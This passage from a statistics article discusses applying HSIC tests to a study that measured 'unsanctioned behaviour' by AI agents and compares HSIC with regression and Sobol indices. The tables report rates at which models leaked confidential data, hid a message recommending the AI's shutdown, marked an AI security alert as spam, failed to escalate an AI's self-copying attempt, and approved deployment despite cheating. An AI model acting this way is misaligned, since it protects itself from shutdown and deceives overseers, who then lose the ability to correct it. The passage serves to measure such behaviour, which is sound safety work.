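In the experiment closest to such a screen, published in April 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues measured "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that people would disapprove of. They preregistered their research questions and built 11 environments from six scenarios. The last column of the table combines all 23 models.

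| Scenario | Example of unsanctioned behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Company email agent (three versions) | Leaking confidential information | 9–33% |
| Email-drafting assistant | Not sending a requested email that opposes a hardware purchase | 10% |
| Message-sorting assistant (three versions) | Hiding a message that recommends shutting down the AI | 5–6% |
| Spam filter | Marking a security alert about an AI as spam | 6% |
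| Security analyst (two versions) | Not escalating an incident in which an AI tried to copy itself elsewhere | 7% and 48% |
| Reviewer of AI test results | Recommending deployment despite signs of cheating | 51% |

In the reviewer scenario, many models did not read all the transcripts, so the high rates do not necessarily mean that the models intended harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues made some values of the 12 features more common because they expected them to cause more unsanctioned behaviour. They call the first six features in this table strategic because these should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals.

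| Feature | Number of values | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | 2 | Present (89%) |
| Conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | 2 | Present (75%) |
| Threat to the AI | 3 | Replacement (50%) |
| Human oversight of actions | 2 | None (75%) |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | 2 | Yes (85%) |
| Stated privacy of the AI's reasoning | 8 | Not visible (25%) |
| Instruction about misaligned behaviour | 5 | Neutral (45%) |
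| Instruction about acting independently | 5 | Strong independence (40%) |
| Instruction about how to reason | 6 | Two values at 30% each |
| Amount of irrelevant content | 2 | Full (80%) |
| Date | 8 | All equal |
| Name of the tag around the reasoning | 8 | All equal |

GPT-5 judged the transcripts. For each environment, it received a description of the specific behaviour to look for, which the researchers refined until mistakes were rare. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

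$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsanctioned})}{1 - P(\text{unsanctioned})} = b + c_1(F_1) + \cdots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Each value of each feature $F_i$ has its own coefficient, so a feature's effect need not rise or fall steadily. The model does assume that the effects of different features add together. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 corresponds roughly to a change in probability from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, or from 33% to 50%.

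The stated goal, the goal conflict, and the instructions about misaligned behaviour and independence had the largest effects. When the stated goal or the goal conflict had a significant effect in a given model and environment, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The tag name had very little effect. Whether the action would work also had very little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences closely. Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regression explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models.

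The goal results depend heavily on one environment. In it, the three Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the requested email unless there was a goal conflict, and many of their refusals were requests for clarification. Excluding this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour greatly reduced the effects of the stated goal and the goal conflict for the more capable half of the models.

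Because the researchers assigned the features at random, the estimates support causal conclusions within these environments. It is less clear how well they apply elsewhere, because the environments were adjusted and because the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they might be in a test.

### What HSIC would add to this experiment

The study already has most of what an HSIC screen needs, including independent draws from known distributions, a yes-or-no output, thousands of runs for many pairs of model and environment, and public transcripts. An analyst could treat each pair separately and shuffle one feature at a time among that pair's runs.

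In 74 of the 253 pairs, no run showed unsanctioned behaviour, so no test could flag anything. The researchers collected more runs for some pairs than for others to reduce the uncertainty of their estimates. If interim estimates of the features' effects influenced when they stopped collecting runs, the p-values would not be exact.

For the remaining pairs, a screen could detect fairly small effects. Claude Opus 4.5 withheld the email in 344 of 2,420 runs. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 features, a test of human oversight would have 80% power to detect a difference of about six percentage points in how often the model withheld the email. A test of the stated goal would need a difference of about eight points for the same power, because only 11% of runs had no goal.

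But testing the 12 features one at a time with HSIC would add little to the regression. Five have only two values, and for a yes-or-no output, HSIC then gives the same p-value as a classical permutation test. The other seven are categorical, and the regression already fits a separate coefficient to each value. A kernel could treat similar statements about the privacy of reasoning as partly alike and so combine their evidence, but a suitable prior in the regression could do the same.

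HSIC would be more useful for combinations of features. The additive regression has 41 free coefficients besides the intercept, and including all 66 pairs of features would add 734 more. HSIC could test the pairs without estimating these coefficients, but a joint test also flags a pair when only one of its features matters. A total-order test could check whether each feature matters in any combination.

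Järviniemi and colleagues did little testing for interactions. They checked whether the action's chance of success mattered more when the model had a goal, was not overseen, or was given particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They expected interactions to be smaller than individual effects and to average out across models and environments.

However, their own check of the regression doesn't rule out interactions between features. For a few model-environment pairs, they ran a random selection of feature combinations 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. Even with extra environment-specific features, the regression captured only about half of the predictable variation on average. Interactions could explain some of the rest, as could details the regression left out, such as which transcripts the reviewer received.

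With HSIC, the analyst could also screen features that are hard to put into a regression, such as the full text of a persona, or replace the yes-or-no label with a graded harm score. The study did not vary persona texts, so testing them would require new runs.

However, an HSIC test would not show the direction or size of each effect, as the regression does. For example, more irrelevant content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. An HSIC test could flag the feature for both companies' models without revealing that the effects were opposite. The regression can also combine evidence from many models in one estimate and account for the other features, whose effects an ordinary HSIC test treats as noise.

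### HSIC, regression and Sobol indices compared

The table assumes that the tester draws the features independently.

| | HSIC test | Logistic regression | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable features | Anything with a similarity function, including texts | Numbers and categories, or texts converted to numbers | Anything the tester can redraw; the single-sample method needs values in order |
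| Assumed form of the effect | None, but the kernel favours some patterns | Effects add up on the log-odds scale, unless the analyst includes interactions | None |
| Runs needed | One random sample | One random sample, with enough unsafe outputs for the number of coefficients | One sample for first-order indices, $n(d+2)$ runs for total indices |
| Result for each feature | A p-value | Direction and size of the effect, with a margin of error | Share of the output's variance |
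| Combinations of features | Joint and total-order tests | Extra coefficients for each combination | Total index |
| Main weakness | No effect size, and unreliable rankings | Misses patterns that the formula leaves out | Total indices are expensive, and first-order indices only detect changes in the average |

Estimating total Sobol indices for the office assistant's 20 features with $n = 500$ would take 11,000 runs. The indices can also make an important feature look minor. A stated goal that raises the unsafe rate from 5% to 15% explains only 2.8% of the variance of the unsafe event, because most of the variation is due to chance. The odds ratio, about 3.4, shows the effect more clearly.

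The tester can apply both HSIC and regression to the same 500 runs. HSIC can screen the persona text and check for patterns that the regression formula would miss, while regression estimates the effects of the simpler features.

After picking features with HSIC, however, the tester should use new runs to get unbiased estimates of their effects, because estimates from the original runs tend to be too large. Suppose a stated goal raises the risk from 8% to 12%, and the tester has 400 runs, half of them with a goal. A test at the 5% level flags the goal only if the observed difference is at least about six percentage points, so any increase it flags will be at least about 1.5 times the true increase of four points.
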